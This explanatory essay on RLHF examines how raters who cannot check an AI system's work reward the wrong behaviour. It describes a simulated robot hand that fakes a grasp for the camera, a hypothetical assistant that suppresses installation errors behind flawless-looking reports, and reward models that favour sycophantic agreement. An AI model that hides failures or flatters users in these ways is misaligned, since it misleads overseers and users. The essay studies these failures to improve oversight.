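# Learning from Raters Who Do Not Know the Limits of Their Own Knowledge

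## How AI systems learn from ratings, and when raters cannot check the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they want something they can recognise but cannot define precisely enough to program, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. A person called a rater compares outputs and picks the better one. The developers fit a second model to many such choices, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and developers of leading language models have used the method extensively since.

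RLHF depends on judging work being easier than doing it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains why the data work so well with the core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is often true, and someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise one. But people also rate code they have not run and accounts of work they did not watch, and they do not always realise how little they have checked. Developers train on those ratings too, so it matters how a learning system interprets them.

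### From a choice to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the procedure on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, so they did not have to give numerical scores. They could also mark the clips as equally good. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers excluded the pair from the data. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

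The choices go into a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in an output and returns a single number. Nobody tells the network what the number should be. Developers adjust it until the outputs that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the outputs they passed over. If r is the reward model's score, then in the usual form the predicted probability that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

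P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen output scores one point above the rejected one, that probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the probability is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31, so training adjusts the two scores more. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

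The last step trains the AI system itself. Seen as a rule for choosing actions, the system is a *policy*: for each situation, it gives a probability to everything it might do next. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

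maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, KL measures how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because they can trust the reward model only on outputs that resemble the ones raters compared. It restrains how far training changes the model but does not make the ratings more accurate.

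OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes teaching a simulated robot to backflip with about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a rater's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which gave the policy a starting point, and then ranked the models' outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs. Raters preferred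 the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The main measure of success was again what raters preferred, although the team also found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can also train the policy on the same pairs of chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Any fault in the raters' choices still affects the policy.

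RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on the result of the check. They have also passed much of the comparing to automated judges, language models that do the rater's job. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an automated one costs less than a cent. These substitutes have not completely replaced people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used after the initial training. Lambert also cites work in which sending the challenging comparisons to people and most of the rest to automated judges worked best. If that becomes normal practice, human raters will spend more of their time on the outputs that are hardest to judge.

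### Looking good and being good

What developers would like to maximise is the *true value* of an output, meaning the worth the rater would give it if they knew everything relevant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define it for a system that acts over many steps. Each state s of the world carries a reward R(s), and a whole sequence of states is worth its *return*:

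G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T).

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and can make later steps count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

But R exists only in the rater's head, and no step of RLHF measures it. The reward model learns from raters' choices, which depend on how outputs look to them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) conclude that because developers train the reward model on approval rather than actual desirability, a policy can gain by exploiting the difference between what is good and what raters mark as good.

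This happened almost as soon as the method existed. In one of the 2017 experiments, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters judged its progress on video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), the raters sometimes believed that the hand held the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

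The procedure worked as designed. The raters wanted a grasp and picked clips that appeared to show one. A reward model that predicted those picks perfectly would still have scored the fake grasp highly, and the policy would have met its training objective by producing more fake grasps. This could happen without any part of the system intending to deceive. More ratings from the same camera angle would have reinforced the reward model's error. The option to answer "unable to compare" would not have helped either, since a rater who believes the ball is in the hand has no reason to use it.

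### Why a rater may be unable to check

The white lines worked because the raters lacked one piece of information that the researchers could supply. Raters often have this kind of problem because they cannot see part of the work. A chatbot that searches the web reads pages that its user never opens, and Lang and colleagues point out that the user is still asked to give the answer a thumbs up or down. A software agent may run dozens of commands in the background and show only the end result. A smarter or more patient rater who saw only the same information would do no better.

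In other cases the rater can see all of the work but lacks the competence to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the reader can see every line and may still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time. Time limits therefore cannot fully explain the missed errors, but the experiment does not cleanly separate people who could not find them from people who stopped looking.

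Sometimes a rater has three minutes to find a fault that would take an afternoon to find. Three to five seconds was reasonable for comparing two short clips of a robot, but it would be far too little for a long legal memo or a thousand lines of code. Raters often earn a fixed amount per example, as Casper and colleagues note, which gives them a reason to hurry.

These obstacles need different remedies. Better pay or a lighter workload can give raters more time, and another camera or a full log can show them what they were missing, but neither gives a layperson the expertise of a number theorist. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class haste and missing information as problems that developers could address with better practice within RLHF. They class the difficulty of the task itself as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require a method other than RLHF.

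In practice these cases overlap. A rater may have access to a log of thousands of lines, but if they have no time to read it, it is effectively hidden from them. Casper and colleagues make the same point about limits on time, attention and care in general. A theory of raters who see only part of the work can therefore also cover some raters who are short of time. It fits less well when the reader of the proof is out of their depth, because that reader has all the evidence but cannot tell what it shows.

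### Three reports

Lang and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that installs software for a user and can suppress error messages. Suppose the assistant writes a short report after each job, and a rater reads two of these reports and picks the better one without ever inspecting the machine.

| Report | What happened | What the rater reads | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The program works, apart from one feature | A description of the installation, with the limitation disclosed | 2 |
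| B | The installation failed, and the assistant suppressed the error | A description of a flawless installation | 0 |
| C | The program works completely | The same text as B, word for word | 3 |

The true values are assumed, and as with reward scores, only the differences between them matter. The correct order is C, A, B. Work with one disclosed limitation is worth somewhat less than perfect work and much more than a concealed failure.

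A rater who sees only the reports cannot produce that order, because B and C have identical text and the rater has to treat them alike. Ranking the flawless-looking report above A is right for C but wrong for B, and ranking it below A is the reverse. More skill, patience or raters would not help. Letting the reward model read the complete installation log, which does distinguish B from C, would not be enough either. The ratings would still contain no sign that the distinction matters, because no rater ever chose differently on account of it.

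Real cases are rarely this stark. A report on a failed job usually differs somewhere from a report on a successful one, and a rater may know from experience how often the assistant's installations go wrong. But the stark case isolates the point at which RLHF has to interpret a person's choice. Suppose the rater compares report A with a flawless-looking report and picks the flawless-looking one. A learner that takes the choice at face value will assign a higher value to text that mentions no limitation, and will therefore reward B exactly as much as C. But the rater could have picked that report by mistake, barely noticed the difference between the two, or weighed them carefully and assumed that no mention of an error meant no error. All three kinds of rater may value working software in the same way, and one choice is not enough to tell them apart.

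## Being wrong, being unsure and being unaware

Preferring a report that mentions no errors to report A is a sensible bet if the assistant almost never hides errors. Such a report then usually describes a working installation, and a rater who picks report B has been unlucky. The bet is a poor one if the assistant often hides errors.

Let q be the share of clean-looking outputs that hide a failure, and let p be the probability a rater assigns to a clean-looking output hiding one. A calibrated rater has p close to q, whereas an *unaware rater* has p far below q and reports no doubt.

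Suppose one clean-looking report in five hides a failed installation, so q = 0.2. A rater with p = 0.2 who approves such reports will be wrong about 20% of the time, but could roughly predict that rate. A rater who answers "unable to compare" is unsure, and the developers can see that from the answer. A rater with p = 0.01 is unaware, because they expect one mistake in a hundred approvals and make about twenty. The definition has no exact cut-off. Because q depends on the system, the same person can be calibrated about one assistant and unaware about another.

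A rater who cannot tell report B from report C may still know how often clean reports turn out to be false, so they are not necessarily unaware. But they cannot get that knowledge by examining their own impressions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if an observer perceives two situations identically, any honest self-report will be the same in both. The rater will therefore answer "are you sure?" the same way for B as for C. To discover the difference, they need help from someone who can see it, such as a colleague who has read the installation log.

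### A low estimate and a missing idea

An unaware rater may have thought about suppressed errors and judged them very rare, or may never have thought about them at all. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what happens at the extreme:

new odds of failure = old odds of failure × (probability of the evidence if there is a failure ÷ probability of the evidence if there is none).

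Suppose the rater notices a warning sign that is 20 times more likely after a failed installation than after a successful one. If p was 0.01, it rises to about 0.17. If p was exactly 0, the odds were 0 and stay 0, however strong the evidence is.

Someone who has never considered a possibility will act as if its probability were 0, but is not certain that it is false. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), an economic theory paper, explains the difference by how a question affects people. The question "Have you considered that the assistant might suppress errors?" contains no evidence about this assistant, so it gives a rater who is certain that the assistant never suppresses errors no reason to change their mind. But a rater who had never considered this may realise that they left something out, and form an estimate for the first time.

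Economists and logicians usually use "unaware" only for this second person. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives the example of an investor who believes a firm is profitable and has never heard of the type of fraud that hides its losses. The wider definition used for raters also covers an investor who knows about the fraud but badly underestimates it. The two investors' choices may look identical, but a simple question might be enough to help the one who has never heard of the fraud, while the other needs evidence of how common it is.

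### Other reasons for a bad rating

Collecting more data reduces the effect of random error but not of unawareness. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, their mistakes go in both directions and mostly cancel out in a large sample. But if a hundred raters all have p near 0, they will all approve report B, and their agreement will look like reliability.

A known bias is easier to correct for than unawareness. Developers who know that raters favour long answers can estimate the size of the effect and subtract it. To correct for unawareness in the same way, they would need to know how often work that looks clean fails, which is hard to find out when nobody can check the work.

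Two raters can also disagree because they want different things. One may care about the feature that is missing according to report A, while the other would never use it. Showing both raters the complete log helps to distinguish missing information from a difference in values, because only a choice that came from missing information should change. A dishonest rater, who suspects a failure but approves the report to finish sooner, has a reason to behave better if the developers pay for accuracy, but an unaware rater is already giving their honest opinion.

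Some raters give high ratings despite having doubts. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an automated judge of teaching videos by planting errors in its output and asking experts to verify it. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, hardly more than the 17% for correct output. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found a similar pattern for some fallacious arguments, particularly hasty generalisations, which people rated fairly highly while reporting lower confidence. These raters were wrong but not fully unaware of it. A developer who records only ratings cannot tell them apart from raters who had no doubts.

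### How training can make a calibrated rater unaware

A rater can start with an accurate p and become unaware without changing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant handles 1,000 installations, of which 200 fail, and it learns during training to conceal more of the failures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, with a clean report | 800 | 800 |
| Failures disclosed | 160 | 40 |
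| Failures hidden behind a clean report | 40 | 160 |
| Clean reports in total | 840 | 960 |
| q | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A rater with p = 0.05 was right before training and is wrong by a factor of more than three afterwards. Nothing in the clean reports reveals the change. The rater sees disclosed failures fall from 160 to 40, but would see the same fall if the assistant had become better at its job. Experience with the reports could therefore lower p while q rises.

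The assistant may fail less often and still become more misleading. If failures fell to 100 and it hid 80 of them, q would be 0.08, higher than at the start. If failures fell to 50 and it hid 30, q would drop to 0.03. RLHF does not necessarily raise q, but it rewards clean-looking reports whether the assistant fixed the installation or hid the error. The rater's p does not change unless somebody checks a sample of the work and tells the rater the result.

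### People with half the facts

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice that they are missing information. They recruited 1,261 Americans online and asked them to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The rest read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, with 503 reading those for merging and 506 reading those for staying separate.

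People with about half the facts rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did. The estimated difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 either way. They also felt equally competent to decide. But their choices depended strongly on what they had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, and the share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who had read the case against. Both partial groups were also more confident than the control group, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

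The researchers then gave half of the people in each partial group the missing arguments. They had predicted that people would keep their first opinion, and about two-thirds did. But enough changed their minds that both groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as the control group. Confidence fell from 71 to 67. The missing arguments had mattered to these people, although they had not noticed that anything was missing.

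Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that the result may seem obvious, since nothing in the article hinted at a missing side. The school was also fictional, and few people would have had strong opinions about it. The lack of a hint is realistic for rating AI outputs, because successful concealment leaves no hint either. The experiment is less informative about raters who know that someone might be withholding information.

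### Silence as bad news

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, put people in that position. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to a "sender", who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A "receiver" then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Everyone knew these rules and that a blank message meant the sender had chosen silence.

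In theory, receivers should infer from silence that the hidden number is 1. A sender with a 5 gains by reporting it, so silence implies 4 at most. A sender with a 4 then gains by reporting that, and the same reasoning applies down to 2. The 324 participants behaved only partly as the theory predicts. When players received no feedback, senders reported nearly all the 5s but fewer than half of the 2s. When senders stayed silent in those sessions, the hidden number averaged 1.73 or 1.80, depending on whether players kept the same role, while receivers guessed 2.24 and 2.28 on average. Receivers treated silence as bad news, since they guessed below 3, the average of all five numbers, but their guesses were still too high.

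Senders predicted this fairly accurately and withheld numbers when doing so benefited them. A policy in training would not need to make this prediction, because outputs that benefit from a rater's trust would score higher.

Receivers guessed much more accurately in sessions where the researchers told players the true number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, receivers in those sessions guessed 1.50 on average, when the true average was 1.46. Without feedback, the gap over the same rounds was still between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the stakes tenfold did not significantly reduce receivers' losses. Showing players how often senders had reported each number, after the 45 rounds, did not help either.

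To explain the guesses, Jin and colleagues fitted a model that included a "naive" receiver, who treats all five numbers as equally likely even after silence. This receiver resembles a rater who keeps the same p while the system learns to conceal more. Their estimates of receivers' overall naivety were imprecise, ranging from about 3% to 59% in the sessions without feedback. The improvement with feedback is clearer evidence, but it depended on revealing the truth after every guess, which seldom happens for raters who assess work they cannot check.

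### Do the least skilled overestimate themselves most?

The best-known claim about unawareness is the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, named after a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In one of their tests of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter of participants scored around the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people need the same skills to do a task and to judge how well they did it, so those who lack the skills cannot see their own mistakes.

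Critics reply that the pattern can arise even if skill has no effect on self-knowledge. A low score is partly bad luck, so through regression to the mean, someone who estimates their usual ability correctly will seem overconfident after a bad test. The usual measure of overestimation also subtracts the test score from the self-estimate, so a low score makes the difference larger. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an earlier quiz of 2,043 hospital visitors. The bottom quarter scored about 35% and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtraction makes the bottom quarter appear overconfident by about 35 points and the top quarter by about 15, although neither group's rating tracked its knowledge.

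Asking people how confident they are in each answer gives a better test. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 current and former students 48 puzzles to measure their skill and 90 more on which they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The familiar pattern appeared when people estimated their overall performance, but the researchers attributed it overwhelmingly to differences in performance. On individual puzzles, poor performers were less confident than good ones. The weakest participants still averaged about 2.3 on the confidence scale while scoring barely above chance, which could count as overconfidence. But the best participants gave similar ratings to the puzzles they got wrong, so the researchers suggest that 2.3 may just be how people express uncertainty.

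Researchers still disagree about whether the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* found that autistic participants judged themselves more accurately than non-autistic ones, and argues that an artefact would have affected both groups equally. This does not settle the question, because two groups with different default self-ratings would also show different errors. It is also not safe to assume that people are generally overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on reliance on AI assistants, the 704 participants underestimated their test scores on average, and their confidence predicted which of their answers were right better than chance.

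The most useful finding for raters may be one that both sides can accept, which is that poor performers in the 2022 experiment were worse at telling their correct answers from their mistakes. A rater who lacks the knowledge for a task may therefore admit to being generally unsure and still be unable to say which ratings to discount. Expertise does not guarantee self-knowledge. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists, too, usually believe they understand more than they do.

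### From the laboratory to paid raters

Professional raters do the same kind of task thousands of times, so they might learn their limits in a way that participants in a short experiment cannot. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) examined 541,621 decisions by 483 bookkeepers who checked an AI system's classification of transactions. The system was also trained on their corrections. Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as surviving if no other reviewer overturned it.

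Speed, consistency and rarely changing one's mind did not predict accuracy. Among reviewers who seldom revised their own decisions, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's 5.2%. The less accurate group scored higher on a measure of decisive behaviour. The survival rate of corrections also stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a reviewer's first week to beyond their sixteenth. Sinha and Pandey take this as evidence that ordinary experience does not improve people's knowledge of their own accuracy.

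That conclusion needs caution. The researchers sorted reviewers into the two groups by survival rate, which guaranteed a gap between them, though not one this large. With overall survival near 99%, the inaccurate group can have made only a small share of the corrections, so any improvement in that group would barely change the tenure figures. A correction may also survive because nobody looked at it again. The study inferred confidence from behaviour without asking reviewers about it, so some of these reviewers may have been careless rather than unaware. All the data came from one accounting platform, and at least one of the two authors works at an accounting software company.

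In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which 2,784 online crowdworkers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the workers and all correct for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how often they accepted later errors, perhaps because they already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure separately. Nobody told them which suggestions had been wrong, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious. Workers with a more favourable attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, accepted more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth did not help, though it was only £0.75.

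The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the emissions classification rules to catch. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so their pace was little help in identifying the errors they missed.

Feedback can help in repetitive paid work too. Nakamoto and Mori (2025), in *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback*, asked 128 students to set a target for a five-minute typing task and paid them only if they reached it. Without feedback, 23% succeeded, whatever their skill. Success rose to 76% when students saw their own practice score and to 70% when they saw other people's scores. But typing can be scored immediately, while judging the quality of a legal memo or a software installation may take hours.

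The laboratory results therefore apply best where paid raters also lack feedback, and less well where somebody regularly audits their work. They do not show how common unawareness is among people who rate AI systems. To measure that, researchers would have to ask raters how likely a hidden failure is, then inspect the same outputs to see how often one occurs.

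## The Boltzmann-rational rater: mistakes as random noise

Developers cannot learn from ratings without assuming something about how raters go wrong. They usually assume that mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in value grows. A rater who behaves this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, a name borrowed from a formula in statistical physics. If G(a) and G(b) are the true values of two outputs, the rater picks a with probability

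P(a over b) = σ(β(G(a) − G(b))).

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the reward model's formula, and the positive number β measures how strongly the rater's choices respond to value. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the penalty in training. The rater chooses almost at random when β is near 0 and nearly always picks the better output when β is very large.

Reports A, B and C from the installation example have true values of 2, 0 and 3. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational rater picks A over B with probability σ(2), or 88%.

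| Choice | Gap in true value | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| A over B | 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| C over B | 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.99% |

A rater who reads only the reports would pick C over B half the time, whatever the value of β. The formula describes a rater who knows what each output is worth and sometimes makes a random mistake. Developers who fit a reward model in the usual way and treat its scores as true values assume this kind of rater, with β = 1.

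### From sports rankings to reward models

The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons, and statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams from match results. It also works well for ranking chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a public contest in which people made more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models, and each model appeared in over 26,000 of them on average. In RLHF, people compare single outputs, and most outputs appear in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate an output's score from its resemblance to others.

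Sun and colleagues also explain that developers who treat a rating as a match assume each rater judges an output by its true value plus a personal bias, and picks the output with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on zero and the same for every pair of outputs. A normal distribution would give a similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The exact curve matters less here than its centre, because if raters generally overrate reports that mention no errors, the difference between their biases is not centred on zero when one report discloses a problem and the other hides it.

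One reason for the formula's popularity is convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, calls it "deliberately minimal" and credits its usefulness to the simple training objective it provides. There is also a mathematical argument, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the gap d between their values, and write those odds as ψ(d). With three options, the odds of C over B must equal the odds of C over A multiplied by the odds of A over B, so

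ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂).

If better options are also always more likely to be chosen, the only solution is ψ(d) = e^(βd), the Boltzmann formula. But the argument assumes that people choose better options more often. Pitis uses the argument to recommend how an artificial agent should choose, not to describe how people choose.

### Why random mistakes are informative

If raters really were Boltzmann-rational, unlimited choices would reveal almost everything about true value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that the choice probabilities fix the return of every sequence of steps up to a constant. To see why, solve the formula for the gap:

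G(a) − G(b) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, a learner that sees A beat B 88% of the time can work out that A is worth 2 more than B. If C beats A 73% of the time, C is worth 1 more than A. The values of C, A and B could be 3, 2 and 0 or equally 13, 12 and 10, but the same policy would be best in both cases.

A rater who never made mistakes would reveal less. They would always pick C over A and A over B, so the learner would know the order but not whether A is nearly as good as C or barely better than B. The learner needs to know this to choose between a policy that always produces A and one that produces C half the time and B the other half. The second policy averages 1.5, which is worse than A's value of 2 but would be better if A were worth only 1.

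Skalse and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. The result is less sensitive to β, because a learner that assumes the wrong β scales every gap by the same factor, which leaves the order of policies unchanged.

### A majority cannot be wrong

Because β is positive, raters pick the better output more than half the time. Individual raters may often be wrong about a close pair, but the majority of a large enough group will be right. With β = 1, a majority of three independent raters would pick A over B 96% of the time.

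The model therefore cannot represent a majority that is confidently wrong. Suppose B is actually worth 2 less than A, but 73% of raters pick B because it mentions no problems. The learner will infer that B is worth 1 more than A. If 99% picked B, the inferred gap would be 4.6. Adjusting β changes the size of this gap but cannot reverse its sign.

Some departures from the model are visible in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of people who prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which no set of scores can reproduce. A consistent mistake about clean-looking reports is not visible in this way, because scores that put B above A will predict the raters' choices very well, including choices that the developers held back to test the reward model.

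### How much a wrong assumption costs

Skalse and Abate (2022) studied the same formula in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a system infers what someone values from their actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they asked how far a person could depart from the Boltzmann model before a learner that assumed it went wrong. If the learner only has to find the best policy, it can tolerate any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person takes every action with some probability and the best action remains the most likely in every situation. If it has to rank all policies correctly, it can tolerate only a wrong β. A learner that assumes people act perfectly cannot tolerate any departure.

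This partly vindicates the Boltzmann model, but unaware raters break the condition for finding the best policy, because their most likely choice is the wrong one. Skalse and Abate's theorem is about actions, not comparisons, though a learner is in much the same position when raters usually choose B over A.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured the size of the error and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Very small departures from the assumed behaviour can lead the learner to almost entirely wrong values. This can happen with a near-tie. If β = 1 and one output is worth 0.02 more than another, a rater picks the better one 50.5% of the time. A rater with the opposite values would pick it 49.5% of the time, so a shift of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The reversal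 may be harmless if the difference between the outputs is trivial, but it is serious if the difference is important and hardly affects choices, as with a fault that would take an afternoon to find.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a tiny bias that causes a very large error, but it distorts behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

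expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between assumed and actual behaviour.

The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them prefer vanilla.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases, and then with 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers replaced their model of a near-perfect player with one that imitated the real players.

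Skalse and Abate object that two sets of values can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. They add that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. Even if the bound is right, it guarantees a small error only when the model of the person is nearly right. With β = 1, the formula predicts that a rater who knew the true values would choose B over A 12% of the time. If the actual rater chooses B 73% of the time, the model is too far off for the bound to guarantee a small error.

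In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew which bias a person had with learners that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a more distant one was out of sight. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. The learner treated an option the person had not seen as one the person had rejected, and it makes the same mistake when a rater approves report B.

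### Why biases and values cannot both come from the data

A learner cannot infer both raters' biases and their values from the same choices without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

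Several explanations fit the raters who pick B over A. Perhaps they want working software and trust a report that mentions no errors. Perhaps they do not care about the software, like clean text, and choose perfectly. They could even want the installation to fail, believe that B describes a success, and reliably choose whatever they want least. More ratings would not settle which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

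A preference for simpler theories does not rule out the third explanation, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Turning both into their opposites adds almost nothing to the program, so the third explanation is about as simple as the true one. Other bad explanations are even simpler. For example, if a learner supposes that the person wants exactly what they do, it has no biases to describe. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

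Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values or biases that observation alone cannot supply. One example is that β is positive, which rules out people who systematically choose what they want least. Developers could also assume that a rater who has read the full installation log chooses better than one who has not. Most people would accept this assumption, but the learner could not deduce it from the ratings.

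### When rater bias rewards sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace a consistent bias from ratings to a trained chatbot. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt that contains such a belief, they consider pairs of replies in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters pick the agreeing reply with probability P, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits this by setting that reply's reward ln(P / (1 − P)) above the other's. They measure the bias by averaging this gap over all such pairs.

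Shapira and colleagues prove that when some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the reward model scores agreement higher on average than correction if and only if the bias measure is positive. A small amount of training on that reward then makes the chatbot agree more often. If no set of scores fits perfectly, agreement still scores higher on average as long as the bias is large enough relative to the misfit.

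A little training can reduce sycophancy even when raters prefer the agreeing reply in most pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has one agreeing reply and ten equally common corrections. Raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The log-odds of picking the agreeing reply are 0.41 for each of the first nine pairs and −4.60 for the last. Their average is about −0.09, and because it is negative, a little training would reduce sycophancy.

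Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest both explanations but test neither. Raters who unknowingly share the misconception would produce a positive bias even without random noise.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the others.

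This is good evidence that a tilted reward changes behaviour in the predicted direction. It is weaker evidence about where the tilt came from, because the researchers tested finished reward models rather than the people whose choices trained them. The link between average scores and behaviour also holds only for light training. Under heavier training, a few replies with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

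### Good enough for many tasks

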